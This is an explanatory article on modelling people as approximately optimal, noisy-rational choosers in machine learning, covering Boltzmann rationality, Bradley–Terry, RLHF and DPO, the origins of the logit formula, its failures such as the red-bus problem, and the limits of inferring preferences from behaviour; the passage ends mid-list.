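# Modelling people as approximately optimal agents in machine learning

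## What does it mean to model a person as approximately optimal?

In machine learning, modelling a person as approximately optimal means assuming that they mostly do what best serves their own goals, and that their mistakes follow no pattern. Systems that learn from people or work beside them need some assumption of this kind, because a program can record what a person does but has no direct access to what the person wants. Its designers have to supply a rule that connects the two.

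Suppose a robot arm and a person are on opposite sides of a kitchen table, with a cup of coffee on the left and a cup of tea on the right. The person's hand starts to drift left. Someone reaching for the tea would have little reason to move that way, so the person more likely wants coffee, and the robot can start fetching the milk. This guess assumes that people reach fairly directly for what they want. It would fail for someone who habitually swings their arm out to the left.

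Tung, Gupta and colleagues (2026) simulated nearly this situation in *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees*. Their robot had to infer, from the early motion of a joystick-controlled arm, which object on a table the operator wanted. With a cereal box and a banana, it was right 92% of the time when the objects were placed randomly and 100% of the time in the best layout the researchers found. With eight blocks and cylinders, it was right 25% of the time in random layouts and 54% in the best one. The operator was a program that moved straight toward its target, with random noise added to each movement. The scores therefore apply to an operator who behaves roughly as the robot assumes, and a real operator may not behave that way.

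### Rewards, policies and sequences of choices

A reward function gives each outcome or action a number for how much the person values it. Economists usually call much the same thing "utility". Suppose the person at the table values fresh coffee at 4, tea at 2 and an empty cup at 0. The tea is certain, but the lidded coffee cup has a one in four chance of being empty. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the coffee cup, this is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3. The tea's is 2, so a person who maximises expected utility reaches for the coffee.

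Representing somebody's preferences by a single number assumes that those preferences meet certain conditions. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) states the two usual ones: the person can rank any two options, and the rankings are consistent, so that anyone who prefers coffee to tea and tea to water also prefers coffee to water.

Most activity involves a series of choices, each of which changes what is possible at the next step. Researchers call this a sequential decision problem and usually model it as a Markov decision process. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the standard definition, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, the probabilities of the starting states, a reward for every step, and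 a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. A policy is a rule that gives the person's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The action value, Q(s, a), plays the role that expected utility plays in a single choice. It is the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy, usually the best one.

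### Three assumptions about the person

The strictest assumption is that the person is exactly optimal, meaning they always take the action with the highest value. Every observed choice is then a hard constraint on the reward function. If the person took coffee over tea, the learner can rule out every reward function that ranks tea above coffee. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show how a learner can narrow down the candidates this way. The weakness of this assumption is that a single mistake by the person can eliminate the true reward function.

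The noisy-rational model, which the literature mostly calls Boltzmann rationality, allows for slips. A person picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a constant:

P(a) = exp(β · value(a)) / Σ exp(β · value(b))

The sum over every available option b makes the probabilities add up to one. The value is the expected reward for a one-off choice and the action value for a sequential problem, as in the paired formulas in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026). The constant β is the rationality parameter. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they come closer to always picking the best option. *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (2026) treats β as an index of how consistent an individual's decisions are. The exponential form can be derived in several ways, and closely related models include one in which the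 person also gets a bonus for keeping their behaviour random. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the Boltzmann form as the most widely used model of human feedback.

Machines that work with a person often rely on a further assumption, that the partner behaves like the machine itself. Designers can build this in without stating it. In self-play, for example, an agent trains only with copies of itself. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a game based on *Overcooked*, in which two cooks fill pots with onions and deliver soup. At one point the best joint plan is for the person to add an onion to a half-full pot while the agent serves the soup that is ready, but the person goes for a plate instead. An agent that models its partner as optimal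 also keeps heading for a plate, because it predicts that the person will turn round, and the two end up doing the same job.

Researchers sometimes build the assumption into robot planners deliberately. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes a planner that computes one best plan for the robot and the person together, as though the robot controlled the person's movements as well as its own. It recomputes the plan each time the person departs from it.

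### The two-option case, forwards and backwards

When there are only two options, the noisy-rational formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β · value(a)) gives

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (value(a) − value(b))))

Only the difference in reward matters. Values of 103 and 102 lead to the same behaviour as 3 and 2.

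The coffee is worth 3 and the tea 2, a gap of 1. At β = 0, value has no influence, so the person takes the coffee 50% of the time. They take it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 5.

An observer who does not know the person's values can run the calculation backwards. If the person takes the coffee on seven mornings out of ten, setting the probability to 0.7 gives β × gap = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The reward gap is then 0.85 if β is 1, but only 0.17 if β is 5. The choices alone determine only the product, so they cannot distinguish a fairly strong preference in a careless person from a faint preference in a careful one.

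Coffee ranks above tea whichever β the robot assumes, but the assumed value matters when the preference has to be weighed against something else. Suppose fetching coffee rather than tea carries an extra penalty of 0.5 on the same scale. A robot that assumes β = 1 fetches coffee, and one that assumes β = 5 brings tea.

Kaufmann and colleagues report that researchers commonly leave β at 1, and that estimating it requires a calibration case in which they already know the reward. A value of β also means little without its unit. Someone who counts utility in cents instead of dollars has to divide β by a hundred to describe the same behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with this by expressing utility in a fixed number of game tokens, which gives β the same unit in every game.

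### Predicting behaviour and inferring goals

The two halves of that example show the two uses of the model. In the forward use, the designers know the reward function, or think they do, and the model gives the probability of each thing the person might do next. In the inverse use, they observe the person's behaviour and infer the reward function, usually with Bayes' rule. They start with a probability for each reward function, multiply it by the probability of the observed choice under that reward function, and rescale the results to sum to one.

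The reach for the cup is an example of the inverse use. Suppose each cup is 50 cm from the hand, the cups are 60 cm apart, and the hand moves 10 cm straight towards the coffee. Tung and colleagues define the cost of a path as the distance covered plus the distance still to go, which is 50 cm if the goal is the coffee and about 58 cm if it is the tea. With even starting odds and distance measured in units of 10 cm, the probability that the goal is the coffee is now 69% with β = 1 and 98% with β = 5. If the hand instead moves straight up the middle, the odds stay even. This difficulty is common because many goals share their first few actions. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) addresses it by having the robot steer the interaction towards points where different goals require different next moves.

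Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a person's reward function from observed behaviour. It is used to study animal behaviour, and for tasks where people can demonstrate what they want more easily than they can write it as a formula. Several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, so the answer is often a set of candidates even when the model of the person is correct. Besides demonstrations, Jeon and colleagues treat a push on a robot's arm, or a press of its off switch, as a choice that gives evidence about the reward. A person who switches the robot off could have let it continue, so whatever it was about to do probably had a low reward.

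Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the inverse use to language models. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. One answer drafts a polite apology, and the other suggests saying that the student was busy. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, so that the Bradley–Terry formula makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The standard recipe uses one fixed β for every annotator and every comparison. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that this amounts to treating all departures from the true reward as uniform random noise.

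The forward use is most visible in robotics. In a cup-stacking experiment in *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), a robot arm had to anticipate which cups its human partner would pick up so that it could plan movements that stayed out of the way. Many systems combine both uses. Dragan reports an online study in which 234 people solved route-planning puzzles with a robot avatar. Teams finished significantly faster when the robot replanned after each of the person's moves than when it kept to its first plan. They did better still when the robot inferred the person's next target from their movement and replanned before they reached it.

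Assistants face the same pair of problems. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trains an assistant to help a player build a house in *Minecraft* without being told which of more than 10^400 possible houses the player has in mind. The assistant has to predict both the finished house and the player's next action. The researchers tried two main kinds of stand-in for the human player during training. One is based on the assumption that the player acts approximately optimally for a known reward. The other uses behaviour cloning, which trains a model to copy recorded human actions without assuming any goal behind them.

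### Random error, systematic error and misspecification

In the noisy-rational model, "approximately" covers only random errors, each independent of the others. It does not cover systematic errors, which repeatedly depart from the best choice in the same direction and so do not average out.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, illustrate the difference with a person who walks to work. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes the longer route A four days in a row. Most onlookers would predict route A for the fifth day. A noisy-rational model whose reward depends only on route length still predicts route B with high confidence. If the model gives route A a 10% chance each morning, it gives four in a row a probability of one in ten thousand. Its forecast of route A for day five is still 10%, because with the reward fixed, the person's earlier choices don't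 affect the prediction.

An observer who is free to revise the reward function can correct the bad forecast by concluding that the person likes something about route A. But four walks are not enough to tell whether the person does like something about it, such as a park on the way, or has simply never looked at a map.

Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed model of the person and how the person behaves. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, express it as the distance between the policy the person follows and the policy the learner assumes. Some mismatch is unavoidable in practice. Skalse and Abate argue that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would have to answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. The learner can assume the wrong pattern of errors or the wrong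 value of β. It can also assume the wrong list of options, because when it watches a demonstration it has to guess what else the person could have done.

Hong and colleagues mention that a person who isn't used to a robot arm's controls may steer it badly, which leads the robot to infer the wrong goal. If the person wants the coffee but keeps nudging the joystick the wrong way, the arm moves towards the tea. The noisy-rational model doesn't account for repeated mistakes of this sort, so each further nudge makes tea seem more probable.

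## Where does the noisy-rational formula come from, and what does it imply about mistakes?

Psychologists, economists and machine-learning researchers have derived the noisy-rational formula from four different starting points. All four derivations give the same probabilities, but the randomness represents something different in each. In some of them, a person who chooses the less valuable option has not made a mistake.

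### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is available. If a person chooses coffee three times as often as tea when those are the only drinks, they still choose coffee three times as often as tea when juice is also offered. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

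To get from the axiom to a formula, give tea a weight of 1 and every other drink a weight v equal to its odds against tea. Coffee gets 3. Juice gets 0.5 if the person takes it half as often as tea. The odds do not depend on the list, so the same weights work for every list, and since the probabilities must add up to one,

P(a) = v(a) / Σ v(b)

With all three drinks on the table, the person takes coffee 3/4.5 of the time, or 67%.

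The exponential comes from a further assumption, which *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) makes explicit, that the weight v(a) equals exp(β · value(a)). Luce's axiom would also hold if the weight were the value itself. A person who values coffee at 3 and tea at 2 would then choose coffee 60% of the time, compared with 73% under the exponential with β = 1. Without the exponential, choice depends on the ratio of the two values instead of their difference.

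### Random utility

The economist Daniel McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces another derivation back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. In 1927 Thurstone supposed that a person's valuation of each option varies from one occasion to the next, and that the person always takes whichever option has the highest valuation at that moment:

U(a) = value(a) + ε(a)

Thurstone gave the random part ε a normal distribution, which yields no simple formula for three or more options. The noisy-rational formula follows if each ε is drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians also use to model extremes such as a river's highest flood of the year. In this distribution, the probability that ε falls below x is exp(−exp(−βx)).

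*Conditional Logit Models* (2023), a set of University of Chicago course notes, gives the two properties of Gumbel variables from which the formula follows. The difference between two Gumbel variables follows the S-shaped logistic curve, which is the Bradley–Terry model. The largest of several Gumbel utilities is itself a Gumbel utility, located at (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · value(b)). The probability that coffee beats every other drink is therefore the probability that it beats a single rival, the best of the rest. Putting that rival's location into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the general formula for any number of options. McFadden adds that no other independent, identically distributed noise produces Luce's rule.

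The rationality parameter β now sets the spread of the noise, whose standard deviation is about 1.28/β. At β = 1, the standard deviation of the noise in each drink's utility is larger than the one-unit gap between coffee and tea.

In this derivation, the person makes no error. The term ε covers everything that matters to the person but that the observer has not measured. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the economic and machine-learning work on the subject, describes the choice as fully determined from the person's side and random only from the observer's. For example, someone who takes the tea may have a sore throat that the observer doesn't know about. A robot that swaps the tea for coffee would then be overruling a sensible choice, although it would be correcting a mistake if ε were read as human error.

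### Maximum entropy, for single choices and for sequences

A third derivation starts from the observer's incomplete knowledge of how the person chooses. Suppose the options are coffee, tea and nothing, worth 3, 2 and 0, and the observer knows only that the person gets an average reward of about 2.64. That average fits someone who takes coffee 71% of the time, tea 26% and nothing otherwise. It also fits someone who takes coffee 88% of the time and nothing otherwise. Under the maximum-entropy principle, the observer picks the probabilities with the highest entropy, H = −Σ P(a) log P(a), because they assume as little as possible beyond the known average.

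This is a maximisation under two constraints, so each constraint gets a multiplier: β for the average reward, and λ for the requirement that the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to P(a) to zero gives

−log P(a) − 1 + β · value(a) + λ = 0

so log P(a) equals β · value(a) plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives the noisy-rational formula. Here β is whatever number makes the average reward come out right. In the example it is 1, and the formula picks the first of the two people.

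The same probabilities describe a person who maximises expected reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable, H/β, where H is the entropy of their choices. Rawat and Rust find this version hard to motivate, because it is unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own behaviour.

Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied maximum entropy to sequences of choices in 2008. When actions have predictable results, their model gives each path a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Their 2010 work covers environments that involve chance, where a person can only act on what has happened so far. The result is a set of soft Bellman equations:

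Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

V(s) = (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · Q(s, a))

P(a | s) = exp(β · (Q(s, a) − V(s)))

The first line adds the immediate reward of an action to the discounted value of the states it may lead to. The second gives the value of a state. An ordinary Bellman equation would use the largest Q there, and the soft version approaches it as β grows. The third line is the noisy-rational formula again. A program can solve the equations by guessing V and applying the first two lines repeatedly until the values stop changing.

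With Q values of 3 and 2, V is 3.31 at β = 1 and about 3.001 at β = 5. If the formula is derived from an entropy bonus, the excess over 3 is the bonus minus the reward lost through random choices. Rawat and Rust derive identical equations from random utility, with a new Gumbel draw for every action at every step. In that derivation, the excess is what the person gains from being able to choose whichever option suits them best at the time.

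### Costly information

The economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay published the fourth derivation in 2015. Their decision maker does not yet know what the options are worth and has to spend effort to find out. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, works through the case of two options. The person decides how strongly to let the facts guide the choice, and maximises

expected payoff − κ · I

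where I is the mutual information between the facts and the choice, a measure of how much the choice depends on the facts, and κ is the price of each unit. Someone who does the same thing regardless pays nothing. The solution is

P(a | facts) ∝ P̄(a) · exp(value(a) / κ)

so β is 1/κ, the inverse of the cost of attention. The extra factor P̄(a) is how often the person takes option a overall, and it works as a default tendency.

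The default can matter a great deal. Suppose coffee is better than tea by one unit on 64% of mornings, tea is better by one unit on the others, and κ is 1. Under the best plan, the person takes coffee on 80% of mornings overall, including 92% of the mornings when coffee is better and 60% of the mornings when tea is better. They therefore make a systematic error towards coffee when tea is better, even though they are allocating their attention optimally. The plain noisy-rational formula only follows if the options have equal default tendencies.

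The derivation has limits even if we accept its assumptions. Xing notes that the formula does not apply to a person who already knows which drink is better, because they have nothing to find out and take that drink every time. Rawat and Rust point out that Matějka and McKay modelled a single decision. A sequence of decisions would also require a model of how the person's beliefs change.

### Four predictions about mistakes

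Whichever derivation a designer prefers, the plain formula makes predictions that choice data can contradict.

The formula predicts that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. At β = 1, a person picks the worse of two options 27% of the time when the gap in value is one unit, 12% when it is two and 0.7% when it is five. Some other models of noise lack this property. For example, reinforcement-learning programs often explore by acting at random on a fixed share of steps, and a person who erred that way would be as likely to make a serious mistake as a trivial one. In quantal response equilibrium, game theorists also assume that worse mistakes are rarer, and that every player chooses noisily and expects the others to do so too.

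The formula assumes that errors at different moments are independent once the state is known. This assumption failed for the commuter who kept taking the longer route to work. In random-utility terms, it means that the unmeasured reasons for today's choice can't persist until tomorrow, but a reason such as a sore throat usually lasts more than a day. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive and say researchers adopt it for computational reasons.

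The noisy-rational formula requires pairwise preferences to be transitive in a stricter sense than usual, because the logarithms of the odds must add up. If people prefer coffee to tea 73% of the time and tea to water 73% of the time, each comparison has log odds of 1, so coffee against water must have log odds of 2, which is 88%. If the recorded figure is 73% instead, the majorities still put the drinks in a consistent order, but no set of rewards can reproduce all three percentages. Xing proves that, in general, a single reward scale fits a set of pairwise choices if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Attention that varies from one comparison to another generally breaks this condition.

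The last prediction is Luce's axiom itself, that irrelevant alternatives do not affect the odds. It has drawn objections since 1960, when the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out that it gives too much probability to options people see as similar.

### The red bus and the blue bus

The standard example concerns a commuter who is equally likely to drive or take a blue bus. The bus company adds a second bus, identical except that it is red. The commuter does not care about colour, so the two buses must be equally likely. Luce's axiom also requires the odds between the car and the blue bus to stay at one to one. Each option must therefore have probability 1/3, so adding a bus that differs only in colour lowers the predicted probability of driving from 1/2 to 1/3.

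Betancourt (2026) shows in *Discrete Choice Modeling* that if the odds of car against bus are r, adding a duplicate bus lowers the car's share from r/(1 + r) to r/(r + 2). In his reverse example, half of commuters drive and a quarter take each bus until the company withdraws the red one. Under the axiom, some of the red bus's riders switch to cars and the share of commuters who drive rises to 2/3, though one would expect those riders to board the blue bus. Betancourt allows that the predicted shift towards buses could be right if a second bus shortened the wait or added seats, because it would then be more than a duplicate.

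Replacing the exponential with another function does not solve the problem. McFadden shows why with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour. People are evenly split between the pony and either bicycle, and between the two bicycles. Offered all three, half should take the pony and a quarter each bicycle. If a formula depends only on the average value of each option and makes the pony more popular than the first bicycle when all three are available, it must also predict that more people would choose the pony over the second bicycle than would choose the first bicycle over the second. Both of those choices are evenly split, so no such formula fits. Independent normal noise fails for the same reason as independent Gumbel noise.

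The faulty premise is that the random parts of the options' utilities are independent. Someone who dislikes driving today has a reason to take either bus, so the random parts of the two buses' utilities should rise and fall together. In *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, McFadden lets the noise within a group of similar options be correlated, with a similarity parameter σ between 0 and 1. For a car and two buses of equal value, the car's share becomes 1/(1 + 2^(1−σ)). This share is 1/3 when σ is 0 and about 41% when σ is 0.5, and it approaches 1/2 as σ approaches 1. The modeller has to decide which options belong together before fitting the model.

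Deriving the formula from the attention needed to gather information also avoids the problem, as long as the formula keeps the default tendencies. Finding out which of two identical buses has arrived would take attention and gain the traveller nothing, so the two buses share a single default tendency and the car keeps its probability of one half. The problem returns if designers drop the default tendencies to get the plain formula.

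### Duplicate paths for robots

This difficulty comes up constantly in robotics, because the options are often paths through space and nearly every path has close neighbours. Bobu and colleagues describe a person who can pass an obstacle by one path on the left or one on the right, equally good. The noisy-rational formula gives each side a probability of 1/2. If there are two more paths on the right, almost the same as the original right-hand path, the formula gives the left 1/4 and the right 3/4.

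The soft Bellman equations carry the distortion back to the first step. If the three right-hand paths separate only after the person has turned right, the state where they separate is worth log(3)/β more than any one of the paths, which makes turning right exactly three times as likely as turning left. A model that uses the best policy's action values in the noisy-rational formula avoids this distortion at the first step, because three equally good continuations are then worth no more than one, but the duplicates still count where the paths separate.

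The correction in *LESS is More* divides each path's weight by the number of similar paths around it:

P(path) ∝ exp(reward(path)) / Σ similarity(path, other)

The sum runs over all available paths, including the path itself, and β is part of the reward. Similarity is highest when two paths have identical features, such as distance from an obstacle, and falls along a bell curve as the features diverge. In the example, each right-hand path has a total similarity of about 3 and the left-hand path has 1, so each right-hand path gets about a third of the left-hand path's weight, and the left-hand path's probability returns to 1/2. If the bell curve is so wide that all paths look alike, or so narrow that no two distinct paths do, the correction has no effect and the result is the same as under the noisy-rational formula. Bobu and colleagues automatically choose the width that best describes how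 the available paths are spread out.

They tested the prediction on 80 people recruited online, three of whom failed an attention check. Each person saw a grid with an obstacle and picked a path from start to goal. One group chose between a left and a right path of equal length, and 47.5% went left. A second group of 37 had two extra paths on the right. Based on the first group's choices, the noisy-rational model predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, and the corrected model predicted 47.5%. In the experiment, 41% did. This result differed statistically significantly from the noisy-rational prediction but not from the corrected one.

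The study is good evidence that people do not count near-duplicates as fully separate options, but weaker evidence for this particular correction. With 37 people, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so a partial correction that predicted 35% would have fitted about as well. The participants also favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted. Finally, they chose among a few drawn lines, whereas a person moving an arm has no list of paths to choose from.

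The correction also changes what a robot infers from a demonstration. Under the noisy-rational model, a demonstrated path with many close neighbours is weak evidence about the person's goal, because the similar paths share the probability, while a path through a narrow gap has few neighbours and is strong evidence. The number of neighbours has nothing to do with what the person wants. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, Bobu and colleagues found that the robot inferred the goal better when it used the model that had generated the demonstrations, whichever model that was.

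They also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example while keeping it away from a laptop. A robot cannot list every path an arm might take, so it compares the demonstration with a random sample of them. In the laptop task, the corrected model's answers varied less from one sample to the next when the samples contained 100 paths or fewer, but this advantage disappeared at 300. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, the corrected model's answers varied more than the uncorrected model's. The researchers could not test whether steadier answers were more accurate, because they had no independent record of each person's true reward function.

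### Why four derivations agree

The four derivations overlap too much for their agreement to count as four separate pieces of support for the formula. Luce's rule and independent Gumbel noise describe the same choice probabilities. Rawat and Rust show that the entropy bonus equals the average of the random terms that the person sees and the observer does not. Mutual information is a difference between entropies, and the logarithm in its definition produces the exponential in the costly-information model.

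The premises are an axiom about odds, a noise distribution with convenient algebra, a principle for reasoning from limited knowledge and an assumed penalty on attention, and none of them came from observing people. According to the website Decision Science News, Luce proposed the axiom about odds as a deliberately simple theory, so that when some behaviour violated it, researchers could see which part needed more work. The derivations end in the same formula, so choices that contradict it count against every set of premises that produces it.

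## Why do researchers keep using it?

The noisy-rational model is still the default in 2026. Guides published that year on training language models present the Bradley–Terry model as the normal way to turn people's comparisons into rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it as the standard framework for reward models, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) as part of the standard recipe, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) as the basis of the most common training objective. Raheja and Pochhi's *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) compares seven methods of training on preferences and lists four as assuming the Bradley–Terry model.

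Even designs that start from people's limitations tend to keep the noisy-rational formula. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) sketches a robot that models people as acting partly from habit, but uses the formula for their deliberate actions. Few of these writers think the formula is literally true. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, introduces the Bradley–Terry model as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process". Researchers keep the formula for both practical and philosophical reasons, most of which support something weaker than the formula itself.

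### An easy fitting problem

The model adds only one parameter, β, to the reward function, and developers usually fix even that. It also makes the reward function easy to fit. Suppose the reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as an answer's length and politeness. Let d be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one, and w the unknown weights. With β set to 1, the log-likelihood of a set of comparisons is

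Σ log logistic(w · d), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The logarithm of the logistic function curves downwards everywhere, so this sum is concave in w. It has no false peaks, so a program that keeps moving uphill will approach the best fit. Statisticians call this logistic regression. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) trace its use with Bradley–Terry back to 1973.

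Each step of the fitting also takes little computation. A comparison moves the weights in the direction d, scaled by one minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. If the model gave that choice a probability of 99.3%, the factor is 0.007. If it gave the choice only 12%, the factor is 0.88, so surprising comparisons change the weights most.

A modern reward model isn't linear, so the guarantee of a single peak no longer holds, but much of the structure remains. Developers typically take a trained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a linear layer that outputs one number. Fitting only that last layer would still be logistic regression on the language model's features.

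Those features matter because the comparisons are sparse. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of competing language models. The site had collected more than 1.7 million votes on 130 models, or over 26,000 per model, which is enough to estimate a separate score for each. In reward modelling, each answer usually appears in only one comparison, so N answers come with N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each answer would require at least on the order of N log N. Features let the model apply what it learns about one answer to similar answers. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network fitted this way recovers the true reward differences as the amount of data grows, but the proof assumes that annotators follow Bradley–Terry.

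None of this is evidence about whether people choose as the formula says. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, say researchers use such simple models mainly because they are tractable. Other formulas also share some of the computational advantages. Kaufmann and colleagues list other curves that turn a reward difference into a probability, including the normal curve in Thurstone's model. With two options and a linear reward, the normal curve also gives a concave log-likelihood. The exponential's simple formula is a clearer advantage with three or more options.

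### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, gave developers another reason to keep Bradley–Terry. Ordinary RLHF first fits a reward model and then trains the language model against it by reinforcement learning, while DPO does both with one formula.

The derivation starts from the goal of the second stage, which is to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage. Let τ be the weight of the penalty. (Papers often call it β, but it is not the rationality parameter.) If π(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x, the best policy is

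π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ) / Z(x)

This has the same shape as the costly-information formula, with the reference model in place of the default tendencies. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = τ · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + τ · log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which no computer can work through. This is the point at which DPO needs Bradley–Terry. Under that model, the probability of preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both rewards contain the same term τ · log Z(x), so it cancels:

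P(a over b) = logistic(τ · log(π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)) − τ · log(π(b | x) / π_ref(b | x)))

Everything left in the formula is a probability that the two language models can compute. Developers adjust π until the recorded preferences are as probable as possible, without building a separate reward model. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. With τ = 1, the formula predicts that annotators pick the preferred answer 80% of the time. With τ = 0.1, it predicts 53%, so training must change the probabilities more to match a strong preference.

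The dependence on the model can cause trouble when annotators choose a over b every time, because the best-fitting probability is then 1, which requires an infinite reward gap. Training keeps pushing the probability of b towards zero, and the penalty for drifting no longer restrains it, whatever the value of τ. Azar and colleagues pointed this out in 2023 and proposed a variant called identity preference optimisation. As Raheja and Pochhi describe it, the variant keeps the two log ratios but trains their difference towards a fixed margin, so training does not keep widening the gap.

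That variant shows that the shortcut uses only one part of Bradley–Terry, its dependence on the reward difference. Z(x) cancels in any method with that property, so the logistic curve is one choice among many. DPO also inherits assumptions unrelated to computation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that fitting a single reward to annotators who disagree amounts to a hidden rule for whose preferences count. DPO keeps that rule even though it removes the explicit reward model.

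### Predicting behaviour in new situations

If a person reaches left for coffee every morning, a program could learn to expect a reach to the left, or it could learn that the person wants coffee. Both lead to the same predictions until somebody moves the coffee to the right. A model based on goals then predicts a reach to the right, even though nobody has recorded one. A model that copies past behaviour may still predict a reach to the left, unless its training data included enough different layouts for it to learn the pattern.

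*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) lists this among the usual reasons for learning a reward function instead of imitating a policy. A reward function is also often much shorter to write down than a policy, and a machine that has one can look for better ways of reaching the goal than the person found.

Language models offer some evidence that going beyond imitation helps. Zeng and colleagues report that models trained only to imitate good answers generally do worse than models that also go through reward learning and reinforcement learning. They attribute this partly to the second group's ability to find good answers that are absent from the demonstrations. The second group also learns from extra preference data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

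However, these models generalise mostly because designers restrict the reward function. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, imagine a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function that explains this assigns one to exactly that sequence of purchases and zero to any other. It fits the purchases perfectly but doesn't help predict what the shopper will buy tomorrow. Designers avoid this problem by making the reward depend on a few sensible features, and they could add the same restriction to almost any model of how people make mistakes.

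If the inferred goal is wrong, the program will carry the error into every new situation. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if the noisy-rational model can't explain what people do when the reward is known, nobody should expect it to recover an unknown reward.

### Some assumption is unavoidable

The most philosophical defence is that a learner needs an assumption about rationality, because behaviour alone never reveals what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this in a general form. They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy p(R) and has to infer both R and p from it.

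Their first theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. Any reward function is therefore compatible with anything a person does.

A more troubling example reverses the person's goals. For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p that does with each reward function what p would do with its negative:

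(−p)(R) = p(−R)

Giving the opposite planner the negative reward function brings back the original behaviour:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

If p is perfectly rational, −p is perfectly anti-rational, which means it always does the worst thing for its own goals. A rational person who values coffee at 3, tea at 2 and nothing at 0 takes the coffee. An anti-rational person who values them at −3, −2 and 0 also takes the coffee, because it has the lowest value. The two would make the same choice from any other menu. The same thing happens in the noisy-rational formula, because exp(β · value) equals exp((−β) · (−value)). Researchers exclude the anti-rational reading only by requiring β to be zero or more.

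More observation doesn't solve the problem, which remains even when Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the person's policy perfectly from the start. This makes it worse than the ordinary ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, where a learner that knows the person is optimal can narrow down the reward function by watching them in many environments. Asking the person what they want doesn't get around the theorem either, because their answer is also behaviour produced by the planner. Whatever policy a machine follows on the person's behalf, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour makes the machine's loss at least half as large as the worst loss any policy could cause.

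Scientists usually deal with problems like this by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and they find that three absurd explanations come out close to the simplest possible:

- The person values nothing and follows a fixed policy.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and greedily collects it.
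- The person gets a penalty of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and greedily seeks it out.

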